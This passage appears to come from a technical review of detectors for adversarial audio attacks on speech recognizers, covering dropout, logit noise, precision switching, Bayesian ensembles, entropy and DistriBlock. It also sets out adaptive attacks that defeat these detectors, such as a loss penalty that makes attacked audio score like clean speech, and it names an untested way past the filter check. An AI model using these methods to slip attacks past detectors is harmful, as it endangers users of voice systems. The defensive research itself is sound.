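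Fewer runs might be enough. For images, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* found that the number of runs hardly mattered above 20. That may not hold for transcripts, because the higher moments depend on rare, large changes that a small sample can miss. An operator could begin with five runs and continue only if the transcripts differ. Most clean recordings would then need a tenth of the computation, but an attack that changes the transcript only occasionally would sometimes go undetected.

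The recognizer must also have been trained with dropout. Otherwise it hasn't learned to work with missing units, and its transcripts of clean speech may vary as much as those of attacked speech.

### Adding noise to the logits

Unlike dropout, logit noising runs the network only once per recording. Park and colleagues then decode four noisy copies of the logits and compare the results with the original transcript.

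The margins measured earlier explain why this should work. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by *g*, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two noises has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance that the lower token overtakes the higher one is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, which Park and colleagues chose, a gap of 5 gives a 12% chance and a gap of 10 gives 0.9%. Over 100 frames that is about twelve swaps compared with one. Other tokens can overtake the leader too, so the real numbers are higher. Too much noise spoils the method. At σ = 5, the chance that some token displaces the leader rose to between 39% and 46% even for clean recordings.

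The score is the character error rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the original transcript. In one of the paper's examples, noise changed the clean transcript "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell". That is one insertion in ten characters, or 10%. An attacked transcript, "is advers", became "iesi hiayof vverse", which is twice as long and therefore has an error rate of at least 100%. The detector averages the four error rates and flags a recording above 60%. (The paper has "below" at this point, which would flag the clean recordings.)

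Park and colleagues tested the method on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, with attacks fed in as files and attacks played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone:

| Attack | Attacked recordings | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box genetic attack | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack built to survive playback | 500 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Metamorph, also built for playback | 16 | 0% | 6.25% |

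The playback results are the most informative because several older detectors failed on playback attacks. One that filters the audio caught all of the Carlini and Wagner examples but missed 98.6% of the 500 playback attacks. Another, which adds artificial echoes, missed 10.6%. The Metamorph result is weak evidence because the test used only four clean recordings and 16 attacks. For attacks hidden in songs, the paper reports a false negative rate of 98.11% but describes the detection as good, so the figure is probably the share of attacks caught.

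Using more noisy copies slightly lowered the false negative rate on the 500 playback attacks, from 2% with one copy to 1.4% with four and 0.4% with eight.

No one in this study attacked the detector itself. Park and colleagues expected an adaptive attack to be difficult because controlling the gaps between logits would take a lot of computation. This is unconvincing. Carlini and Wagner's improved loss already compares the target token with its strongest competitor in every frame, and the attacker only has to demand a larger lead:

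$$\ell(y,t) = \max\left(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

With κ = 10, the optimization continues until the target token leads by 10, which is at the upper end of what Park and colleagues saw in clean speech. Each step takes as much computation as before. The perturbation will probably be louder, but Abdullah and colleagues produced many high-confidence examples on DeepSpeech.

### Changing the numerical precision

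Pizarro and colleagues disturb the recognizer by changing the number format used in its calculations, which requires neither dropout nor random numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but has fewer digits. Switching formats changes the rounding throughout the network. The detector transcribes a recording in all three formats, computes the word error rate between each pair of transcripts, and flags the recording if the average is unusually high compared with clean speech.

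Clean transcripts mostly stayed the same when the number format changed. The exception was a recurrent encoder-decoder trained in FP16, whose word error rate was 2.9% in that format and 5.8% in BF16. The effect on attacks varied widely. Changing from FP32 to BF16 altered 83 of 100 attacked transcripts from a CTC recognizer based on wav2vec 2.0, though only about a quarter of the words changed. Under a psychoacoustic attack, a transformer still produced 93 of 100 target sentences without error after a switch from FP32 to FP16.

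The researchers compared the method with DistriBlock, a detector that reads mean entropy from the recognizer's output probabilities. This also tests evidence from transcripts against evidence from probabilities on the same recordings, although the first comes from three runs and the second from one. The ranges are for models trained in different formats:

| Recognizer | AUROC, comparing transcripts | AUROC, DistriBlock |
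|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Comparing transcripts was competitive only on the recurrent recognizer. On the transformer and Whisper, many attacks produced the same text in every format but could still be detected from the probabilities. However, comparing transcripts needs no access to probabilities and took only 0.08 seconds per recording on a data-center graphics card.

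The three-format defense gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it. Pizarro and colleagues optimized the perturbation for all three formats at once, and every attack succeeded. AUROC on three German recognizers fell to 0.47–0.48, no better than guessing, and the signal-to-noise ratio was only about 1 to 2.4 dB lower than for ordinary attacks on the same recognizers. An attacker can include all three versions of the network in the loss, but dropout creates far too many versions for that, so a perturbation trained on a sample of them has to generalize to the rest. This should make dropout harder to evade, though no one has tested the two defenses side by side.

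All these detectors rely on the attacked model having little confidence in the output the attacker wants, which isn't true of every system. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tested a detector that hides some of the audio tokens from an audio-language model and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. The detector was ineffective because the attack made the models so confident that hiding tokens had little effect.

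## Bayesian networks and ensembles: uncertainty in a digit recognizer

Leaving dropout on turns one recognizer into a collection of slightly different ones. The theory behind this comes from Bayesian statistics, which also provides other ways to build such a collection. Däubener and colleagues tried three of them in a spoken-digit recognizer, with an ordinary network as the baseline.

### A distribution over weights

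Training normally ends with a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network takes all of them into account. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights θ. The training data *D* turn this into a posterior, *p*(θ|*D*), which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The prediction for an input *x* is the average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

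$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

On inputs similar to the training data, all the networks with a high posterior probability should give similar predictions, because the data constrains their outputs there. Their predictions can differ on inputs unlike the training data. If adversarial audio is unlike the training data, it should be detectable by measuring how much the predictions differ.

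Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, comes closest, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference works for larger networks. It takes a family of simple distributions, such as a separate Gaussian for each weight, and looks for the member *q*(θ) that is closest to the posterior. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The posterior itself is unknown, but minimizing this distance is equivalent to maximizing a quantity that can be estimated, the evidence lower bound:

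$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right]$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the training data, and the second penalizes *q* for differing from the prior. After training, the operator draws a few sets of weights from *q* and averages their predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian network with less computation. It treats each random set of switched-off units as one draw from an approximate posterior, so a network trained with dropout needs no further training. The approximation is crude because every draw is the same trained network with some units switched off.

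A deep ensemble needs no prior. The developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the results. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, chose this method for their speech recognizers because it had consistently beaten other ways of generating a set of networks in earlier comparisons. The drawback is having to train every network from scratch.

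### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose *T* networks each give a probability to every one of *K* possible outputs, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is their average. The predictive entropy of the average is

$$H[p(y \mid x)] = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p(y_c \mid x)\, \log p(y_c \mid x)$$

It is 0 when the average puts all its probability on one output, and largest when all outputs are equally likely. An ordinary network has a predictive entropy too, because *T* can be 1. Mutual information requires several networks. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their average:

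$$\mathrm{MI} = H[p(y \mid x)] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p(y \mid x, \theta_t)]$$

Take two networks that have to decide whether a speaker said "five" or "nine":

| | Network 1 (five, nine) | Network 2 (five, nine) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of each network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Both unsure | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

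The average is 50% for each digit in both cases, so the entropy is the same, but only confident disagreement produces mutual information. A bad phone line can make the sound itself ambiguous and leave every network unsure. Confident disagreement suggests instead that the training data didn't determine the answer. Smith and Gal (2018) argued in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that this second kind of uncertainty could identify adversarial images, hypothesizing that such images lie far from natural ones. By that reasoning, mutual information should detect attacks better than entropy, and using several networks would be worth the extra computation.

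### Attacking the digit recognizer

The recognizer in the digit study is a small hybrid. Its acoustic model has two hidden layers of 100 units and outputs a probability for each of the 95 states of a hidden Markov model. Däubener and colleagues trained it on about 8,000 recordings of digit sequences and built four versions:

| Acoustic model | Networks averaged | Word error rate on clean speech |
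|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 2.7% |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 1.9% |

Dropout needed 100 runs because recognition was worse with five.

The attacks were white-box and targeted, and each target text was a random sequence of one to five digits. The researchers used forced alignment, which finds the best match between a text and the frames of a recording, to choose the state the acoustic model should output in each frame. They then used projected gradient descent to push the model's output toward those states. They report the maximum perturbation as a plain number, such as 0.05, and give no signal-to-noise ratio, so it is hard to tell how audible the attacks were.

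Random weights make a network harder to attack, and Däubener and Fischer (2022) explain why geometrically in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*. The attacker computes the best direction in which to change the input for one random draw of the weights, but the network classifies the input with another draw, for which the best direction is different. Averaging the gradient over more draws usually strengthens the attack but can't completely remove the mismatch.

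In the digit study, averaging gradients over multiple draws weakened the attack, and the decoder more often returned the original digits. Däubener and colleagues suspect this happened because the decoder looks for a consistent path through the hidden Markov model. They therefore computed each gradient from a single draw.

With perturbations of 0.05 and above, the ordinary network's output matched the target text almost 50% better than the output of the three uncertainty networks, whose word accuracy relative to the target was between 0.4 and 0.7. Accuracy on the speaker's original words fell by about the same amount in all four networks, so the uncertainty networks made it harder to insert a chosen text without preserving the correct one.

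How far this protection extends is uncertain. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks on small images. On handwritten digits, the strongest attack cut both networks' accuracy to about 1% or lower. Their attacks had the easier goal of causing any wrong label rather than a chosen sequence, but they also averaged the prediction over ten draws at every step. The deep ensemble in the digit study has five fixed members, so an attacker could optimize against all of them at once, as in the attack on the three-format defense.

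### Detection without attack data

For the detector, Däubener and colleagues computed the entropy in every frame and took the maximum for each recording. They fitted a Gaussian to the maximums from 1,000 clean recordings and flagged a new recording if its maximum was improbable under that Gaussian. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, so it isn't tailored to known attacks.

They repeated this with mutual information and with the variance score from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and tested each version on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings. The table gives the AUROC for a maximum perturbation of 0.05, followed in brackets by the value for 0.02:

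| Acoustic model | Variance | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | – | 0.989 (0.997) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.455 (0.461) | 0.993 (0.964) | 0.990 (0.996) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.637 (0.937) | 0.498 (0.411) | 0.978 (0.991) |
| Bayesian network | 0.667 (0.489) | 0.794 (0.462) | 0.988 (0.998) |

Entropy worked with all four networks, and the ordinary one did as well as the others. The average KL divergence between one sampled network's prediction and the next one's scored between 0.443 and 0.892 at the larger perturbation. Only the ensemble's mutual information beat entropy, but the margin was 0.003, which could easily be chance, and it did worse than entropy on the fainter attacks. The Bayesian methods therefore added little or nothing to detection, although they required 5 to 100 times as much computation.

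The second row of the "five" and "nine" example may explain why, though the study did not test this explanation. If an attack leaves a frame halfway between the spoken digit and the target digit, every sampled network may give the same uncertain prediction. Entropy is then high, while variance and mutual information are close to 0. Ensemble members start from different weights, so they probably differ more than dropout versions of one network, which would fit the ensemble's better result.

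Entropy also did slightly better on the fainter attacks, which makes sense because a louder perturbation gives the attacker more room to make the target states clearly the most likely. This suggests that an attacker can lower the entropy by making the perturbation louder.

### Unusual speech

A detector fitted only to clean recordings flags whatever differs from them, whether or not anyone attacked it. Malinin and Gales measured how well uncertainty separates ordinary audiobook recordings from other natural speech, using an ensemble of six transformer recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. No attacks were involved:

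| Speech compared with ordinary audiobooks | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks that are harder to transcribe | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| English meetings | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| French | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With these values, if an operator fitted the Gaussian to audiobooks and then used the recognizer in meetings, most ordinary speech would look suspicious to the detector. The clean recordings used for fitting have to come from the same speakers, rooms and microphones as the audio the recognizer receives in use, and the operator has to refit the Gaussian when these change. Däubener and colleagues avoided this problem because their clean test recordings closely resembled the ones they used for fitting.

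Mutual information had no advantage on a large-vocabulary recognizer. Malinin and Gales attribute this to speech recognizers being very confident on familiar audio and naturally less so on unfamiliar audio, so plain entropy already reflects the difference. Averaging the six recognizers in an ensemble also reduced the word error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on clear speech, which may be reason enough for an operator to use one.

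### An attacker who lowers the entropy

The attacker in the digit study knew all the weights but did not try to keep the entropy low. This is a serious gap, because entropy is a smooth function of the network's outputs and an attacker can add it to the loss.

Feng and colleagues checked the code behind Smith and Gal's experiments on images and found several errors, including mishandled noisy images and a normalization step applied twice. After they corrected the errors, uncertainty detected attacks no better than chance, and mutual information did no better than entropy.

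They then ran their own test on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. On handwritten digits, Monte Carlo dropout scored only 24.6% against an attack that aimed only to cause a wrong label. Its measured uncertainty was lower for the attacked images than for the clean ones. A two-stage attack, which used 40 steps to cause the wrong label and another 40 to lower the entropy, reduced the score of a more recent variational method from 38.8% to 17.5%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored highest, at 60.2%.

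Speech may be harder for the attacker than images, because an attack on a recognizer has to control many frames rather than one decision, and a single uncertain frame is enough to raise the maximum entropy. This could explain why ordinary attacks raised the entropy in the digit study but lowered it on images. An attack designed to lower the entropy in every frame might still succeed.

Mutual information could become useful again if an attack makes the average prediction confident but leaves small differences between the members. Malinin and Gales found a similar pattern when they gave French sentences to an ensemble that translates English into German. The ensemble often copied the French text with high confidence, and entropy was usually lower than for English (an AUROC of 0.27), but mutual information still reached an AUROC of 0.65. However, an attacker who knows the members can reduce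 their differences too.

### Tests with larger vocabularies

A recognizer for ten digits has few alternatives to choose from, and Däubener and colleagues themselves called for a test on a large vocabulary. The first comparison came from the authors of the competing dropout detector, which measures how far 50 transcripts lie from their medoid. In *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, they compared it with an entropy-based method on DeepSpeech:

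| | Varying transcripts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard attack | 96.5% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, attack trained through dropout | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| AUROC, standard attack | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, attack trained through dropout | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Comparing transcripts was clearly better on the standard attack. On the other attack, the difference in accuracy was one or two recordings. The paper calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't describe how the entropy was computed or how its classifier was fitted. The reported AUROC of 0.92 is also inconsistent with the reported accuracy, because a detector that is right 96.5% of the time on equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings must have an AUROC of at least 0.93. The comparison is a reason to doubt that the near-perfect results on digits carry over unchanged, but it doesn't establish which method is better.

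Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, tested a Bayesian detector on three large recognizers, including a Conformer and one based on wav2vec 2.0. They added a layer with random weights and measured how far its output distribution was from the one for normal speech. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 for an older detector that checks whether part of a recording gets the same transcript alone as it does within the whole recording. Attacks aiming for the transcript "open the door" failed 92% to 94% of the time on average with the Bayesian detector, and 7% to 25% of the time without a defense.

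Yang and colleagues say they optimized the attacks against the recognizer and the detector together, which makes the test stricter than the digit study in one respect. But the attacks were black-box, with at most 10,000 queries, and a white-box attacker could do better. The noise was also fairly loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The reported false positive rate of 5% to 6% would be far too high for a service that is rarely attacked.

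They did not compare the Bayesian layer with the entropy of the recognizer's own output, the baseline that matched the more elaborate methods on digits, so it is unclear whether random weights improve detection on large recognizers. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) applied entropy to large recognizers without a Bayesian network or ensemble.

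## DistriBlock: reading the recognizer's output probabilities

DistriBlock detects attacks using the probabilities that a recognizer already computes during transcription. It requires running only one recognizer once, without modifying it. Pizarro and colleagues first posted the method in 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. The digit study had already shown that entropy can reveal attacks on a small hybrid recognizer. DistriBlock adds five other measures and applies them to end-to-end recognizers with vocabularies of up to 21,128 tokens.

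### From probabilities to a score

At each time step, DistriBlock takes four numbers from the recognizer's distribution over tokens: its entropy and its largest, smallest and median probability. Two further numbers compare the distribution with the one at the next step. The first is the KL divergence. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two distributions, *p* and *q*, is from their average *M*:

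$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, M)$$

The idea behind the two divergences is that speech changes gradually between frames, so neighboring distributions should be similar unless a perturbation disturbs them.

In a made-up example, a recognizer with three tokens processes a recording that lasts two time steps. For the clean recording, it outputs probabilities of (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) at the first step and (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) at the second. For an attacked version, it outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and then (0.25, 0.60, 0.15).

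| Measure | Clean: step 1, step 2 | Clean: mean | Attacked: step 1, step 2 | Attacked: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Largest probability | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median probability | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Smallest probability | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.125 |
| KL divergence to next step | 0.005, none | 0.005 | 0.277, none | 0.277 |
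| Jensen-Shannon divergence to next step | 0.001, none | 0.001 | 0.065, none | 0.065 |

DistriBlock can summarize each measure by its mean, median, maximum or minimum over the recording. Six measures and four summaries give 24 possible scores.

The simplest classifier is a Gaussian threshold like the one in the digit study, fitted to one of these scores. Suppose mean entropy averages 0.25 across clean recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The attacked example is then 6.7 standard deviations above the average, while the clean one is 0.2 below it. The classifier also flags recordings with unusually low entropy, so an attacker has to bring the entropy close to the average, not just below an upper limit.

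Pizarro and colleagues also combined three, five, seven or nine Gaussian classifiers by voting, with each classifier using a different score. Their third classifier is a small neural network with three layers of 72 units that takes all the measures as input. They trained it on only 80 attacks and 80 clean recordings.

The mean of the median probability was the best single score on average, with an AUROC of 0.987 on the recordings used for choosing scores. Mean entropy did almost as well. The median's performance surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. It may work because an attack leaves a little probability spread over the whole vocabulary, even when the top token is far ahead. In a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the median is the probability of a token halfway down the ranking, which is close to zero for clean speech, so this spread would raise it.

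The divergences did worse, with the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence reaching only 0.67. Five of the seven recognizers tested decode one token at a time. When such a recognizer puts most of the probability on one token and then on a different token at the next step, the two distributions can differ greatly even for clean speech.

### Tests on seven recognizers

Pizarro and colleagues tested three architectures: a recurrent encoder-decoder, wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, and a transformer encoder-decoder. The languages were English, German, Italian and Mandarin. For each recognizer, they took 200 recordings of up to five seconds, using half to choose scores and thresholds and half for testing. They assigned each recording a target sentence with as many tokens as the original. Both the Carlini and Wagner attack and the psychoacoustic attack made the recognizers output these sentences almost without error.

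The researchers also made noisy copies of the clean recordings by adding background sounds and room echoes, which raised the English transformer's word error rate from 3.1% to 11.9%.

The DistriBlock paper compares its method with two older detectors. Noise flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript, on the assumption that attacked transcripts change with less noise. Temporal dependency compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole. The table gives the AUROC for telling Carlini and Wagner attacks from clean speech, with the value for noisy speech in brackets. The Gaussian classifier uses the mean of the median probability.

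| Recognizer | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock, Gaussian | DistriBlock, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 0.874 (0.919) | 0.856 (0.824) | 0.998 (0.969) | 0.996 (0.910) |
| Recurrent, English | 0.874 (0.941) | 0.970 (0.969) | 0.999 (0.997) | 0.998 (0.994) |
| Recurrent, English, with language model | 0.935 (0.968) | 0.910 (0.885) | 0.951 (0.945) | 0.983 (0.978) |
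| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 0.899 (0.941) | 0.994 (0.982) | 0.990 (0.957) | 0.985 (0.943) |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 0.873 (0.937) | 0.984 (0.956) | 0.998 (0.986) | 0.964 (0.907) |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.911 (0.955) | 0.983 (0.979) | 0.989 (0.957) | 0.999 (0.980) |
| Transformer, English | 0.910 (0.973) | 0.977 (0.935) | 1.000 (0.977) | 1.000 (0.953) |
| Average | 0.896 (0.948) | 0.953 (0.933) | 0.989 (0.970) | 0.989 (0.952) |

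The averages for psychoacoustic attacks were about the same, although the network was trained only on Carlini and Wagner attacks. Temporal dependency outperformed the Gaussian classifier on one of the two Mandarin recognizers with clean speech and on both with noisy speech.

The Gaussian did worst on the English recognizer with a language model. Using a different score, the highest value the largest probability reached in the recording, raised the AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.99. The best score therefore depends on the recognizer, and choosing it requires sample attacks, even though fitting the Gaussian requires only clean speech.

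DistriBlock added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-center graphics card, far less computing time than running the recognizer 50 times with dropout.

### False alarms

The tables of detailed results treat clean speech as the positive class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of attacks missed, not the rate of false alarms. This is clear from the counts, because replacing clean speech with noisy speech changes the number of "true positives" but not the number of "false positives".

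Pizarro and colleagues aimed for thresholds that miss at most 1% of attacks. On the Carlini and Wagner attacks, the Gaussian missed no more than three in 100 for any recognizer. Its false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of unattacked recordings flagged, was often high:

| Recognizer | Gaussian, clean | Gaussian, noisy | Network, clean | Network, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 4% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
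| Recurrent, English | 0% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Recurrent, English, with language model | 33% | 41% | 14% | 16% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 19% | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 2% | 9% | 11% | 23% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 25% | 31% | 2% | 16% |
| Transformer, English | 0% | 7% | 1% | 14% |
| Average | 12% | 20% | 7% | 19% |

At a 12% false alarm rate, a service with a million recordings and 100 attacks would get about 120,000 false alarms. An operator could reduce these with a stricter threshold but would miss more attacks, and the paper doesn't report how many. Each percentage also comes from only 100 recordings, too few to establish a low rate.

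Voting among seven Gaussians cut false alarms from 33% to 5% on the English recognizer with a language model, but raised them from 4% to 27% on the Italian one.

The short recordings may also have made detection easier. In every targeted attack, the perturbation had to replace a whole sentence within five seconds. If an attacker changed one word in a recording of several minutes, most time steps would look normal and their mean would hardly change. A single uncertain step would still show up in the maximum entropy, but long clean recordings also contain more uncertain steps. An operator could score a long recording in short pieces instead, though each piece would add another chance of a false alarm.

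### Untargeted attacks

Pizarro and colleagues then tried three untargeted attacks without retraining the detector: projected gradient descent, a genetic attack and the Kenansville attack, which removes the weaker frequency components from the speech. The AUROC values are averages over the seven recognizers:

| Attack | Word error rate it caused | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | Gaussian | Network |
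|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 90% to 126% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic | 18% to 44% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Kenansville | 41% to 74% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The genetic attack changed the transcripts least, which may be why it was the hardest to detect. But attacks that make the transcript completely wrong can also go undetected. Projected gradient descent gave the English transformer a word error rate of 102%, and the Gaussian detector caught none of the 100 attacks at the threshold chosen for targeted ones. Attacked audio therefore does not always make the recognizer uncertain, perhaps because an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong text, including text the recognizer outputs with high confidence.

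### An attack that imitates clean scores

The researchers also gave an attacker full knowledge of DistriBlock. To the usual attack loss ℓ, which combines the target text and the loudness, they added a penalty for the distance between the recording's score and the clean average:

$$\ell_{\text{adaptive}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell + \alpha\,\bigl|\bar{s} - s(x+\delta)\bigr|$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of clean recordings, $s(x + \delta)$ is the score of the attacked recording, and $\alpha$ was 0.3. If the score is mean entropy, the penalty pushes the entropy down until it matches that of ordinary speech. Against several Gaussian classifiers that vote, the penalty is the sum of the distances for each score. Against the neural network, it is the gap between the network's output and the value for "certainly clean".

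The attack started from 100 perturbations that already fooled the recognizer and refined them for another 1,000 steps. The loudness limit stayed fixed for the first 500 steps and then fell gradually.

Pizarro and colleagues measured the noise with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the signal-to-noise ratios, in decibels, of short segments. The next table shows how much louder the perturbation became and how accurately the Gaussian classified 100 attacked and 100 clean recordings. The last column is for a second check that filters the audio.

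| Recognizer | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Gaussian's accuracy | Filter check's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 17.79 dB | −1.47 dB | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| Recurrent, English | 14.91 dB | 0.23 dB | 51.5% | 98.0% |
| Recurrent, English, with language model | 17.50 dB | 3.81 dB | 35.5% | 98.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 22.22 dB | −4.28 dB | 43.5% | 92.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 20.58 dB | −12.12 dB | 49.0% | 95.5% |
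| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.93 dB | 1.24 dB | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Transformer, English | 27.85 dB | 1.99 dB | 50.0% | 93.5% |

The attack still produced the target text almost every time, and the Gaussian classifier did no better than guessing. When the attack aimed at each recognizer's best score, the AUROC fell to between 0.25 and 0.43. It is below 0.5 because the penalty pulls attacked recordings closer to the clean average than most clean recordings are. A detector could flag recordings whose scores are unusually close to that average, but the attacker could then aim for the score of a randomly chosen clean recording.

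A vote of nine Gaussian classifiers was right 90% of the time on the German recognizer and 73% on the English recurrent recognizer without a language model, but only 60.5% on average. The neural network averaged 54.1%.

At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the speech, so people would easily hear most of these perturbations. The segmental measure somewhat overstates how loud they are because pauses contain hardly any speech and pull the average down. The German value of −12.12 dB would mean noise with 16 times the power of the speech if it applied evenly to the whole recording. By Carlini and Wagner's measure, the perturbation's peak was only about 27% of the original recording's.

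### Filtering as a second check

Pizarro and colleagues' second check uses the loud noise to detect the attack. It removes everything above 7 kHz, then applies spectral gating, which estimates a noise level for each frequency band and suppresses anything below it. The recognizer transcribes the audio before and after filtering, and another Gaussian flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much.

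By counting word errors, this check averaged 92.4% accuracy for attacks aimed at the single Gaussian and 96.6% for attacks aimed at the neural network. When noisy speech replaced the clean recordings, accuracy fell to 90.4% and 94.6%. The check did worse on the Mandarin transformer, where it got 50 of 200 recordings wrong for attacks aimed at the Gaussian.

The noisy test matters because loud noise alone doesn't indicate an attack. The noisy English recordings, which the researchers counted as legitimate, had an average segmental ratio of 2.75 dB, between the 1.99 dB and 3.81 dB of the adaptive attacks on the two English recognizers with language models. The filter check can separate them because an attacked transcript depends on the added noise and changes when the filter removes it, whereas the transcript of a recording with street noise doesn't depend on that noise.

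Without the filter, the noise protects a user only if someone hears it and becomes suspicious. There may be nobody in the room with a voice assistant, and nobody listens when a program transcribes uploaded files or voicemail. Someone who does hear the noise may mistake it for a bad connection, or become suspicious only after the assistant has carried out the command. Pizarro and colleagues make the same point about an earlier defense that forces perturbations to be audible, noting that attacks with audible noise can still mislead the recognizer.

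The defense against an informed attacker therefore depends on the filter, which the researchers did not attack. None of their loss functions includes the filtered audio. An attacker could add a term that requires the target text both before and after filtering, so that the two transcripts would agree. Gradients pass easily through the low-pass filter. They pass less easily through spectral gating, which switches parts of the sound off, but the researchers used a version written for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for computing gradients. They warn that low-pass filtering and similar changes to the input become less effective once an attacker builds them into the attack. The accuracies above therefore come from attacks that adapted to DistriBlock but not to the filter.

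A second recognizer might be a better backup. The researchers tried their ordinary attacks on eight pairs of recognizers, and the word error rate relative to the target text was between 99% and 106%, so the attacks didn't usefully transfer. Even the attacks on the English recurrent recognizer failed on its counterpart with a language model. This agrees with the earlier evidence on faint attacks, but the researchers didn't test the louder adaptive ones.

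### Quieter attacks in the appendix

Pizarro and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack either remains detectable or becomes so noisy that the filter can catch it. Some results in their appendix don't fit this conclusion. Some versions of the attack reduced the Gaussian classifier's performance to about chance with much less noise than the version in the main text.

One of them attacked two scores at once, the mean of the median probability and the mean KL divergence. Another raised α by 20% after each success, so the attack put more and more weight on looking clean. For each recognizer, the table gives the quietest reported attack that brought the AUROC to 0.54 or lower:

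| Recognizer | Ordinary attack | Quietest attack near or below chance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Italian | 17.79 dB | 6.64 dB (rising α) | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, English | 14.91 dB | 9.51 dB (rising α) | 0.53 |
| Recurrent, English, with language model | 17.50 dB | 3.18 dB (main method) | 0.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 22.22 dB | 21.91 dB (two scores) | 0.52 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 20.58 dB | 17.61 dB (two scores) | 0.44 |
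| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.93 dB | 27.58 dB (two scores) | 0.53 |
| Transformer, English | 27.85 dB | −0.19 dB (main method) | 0.25 |

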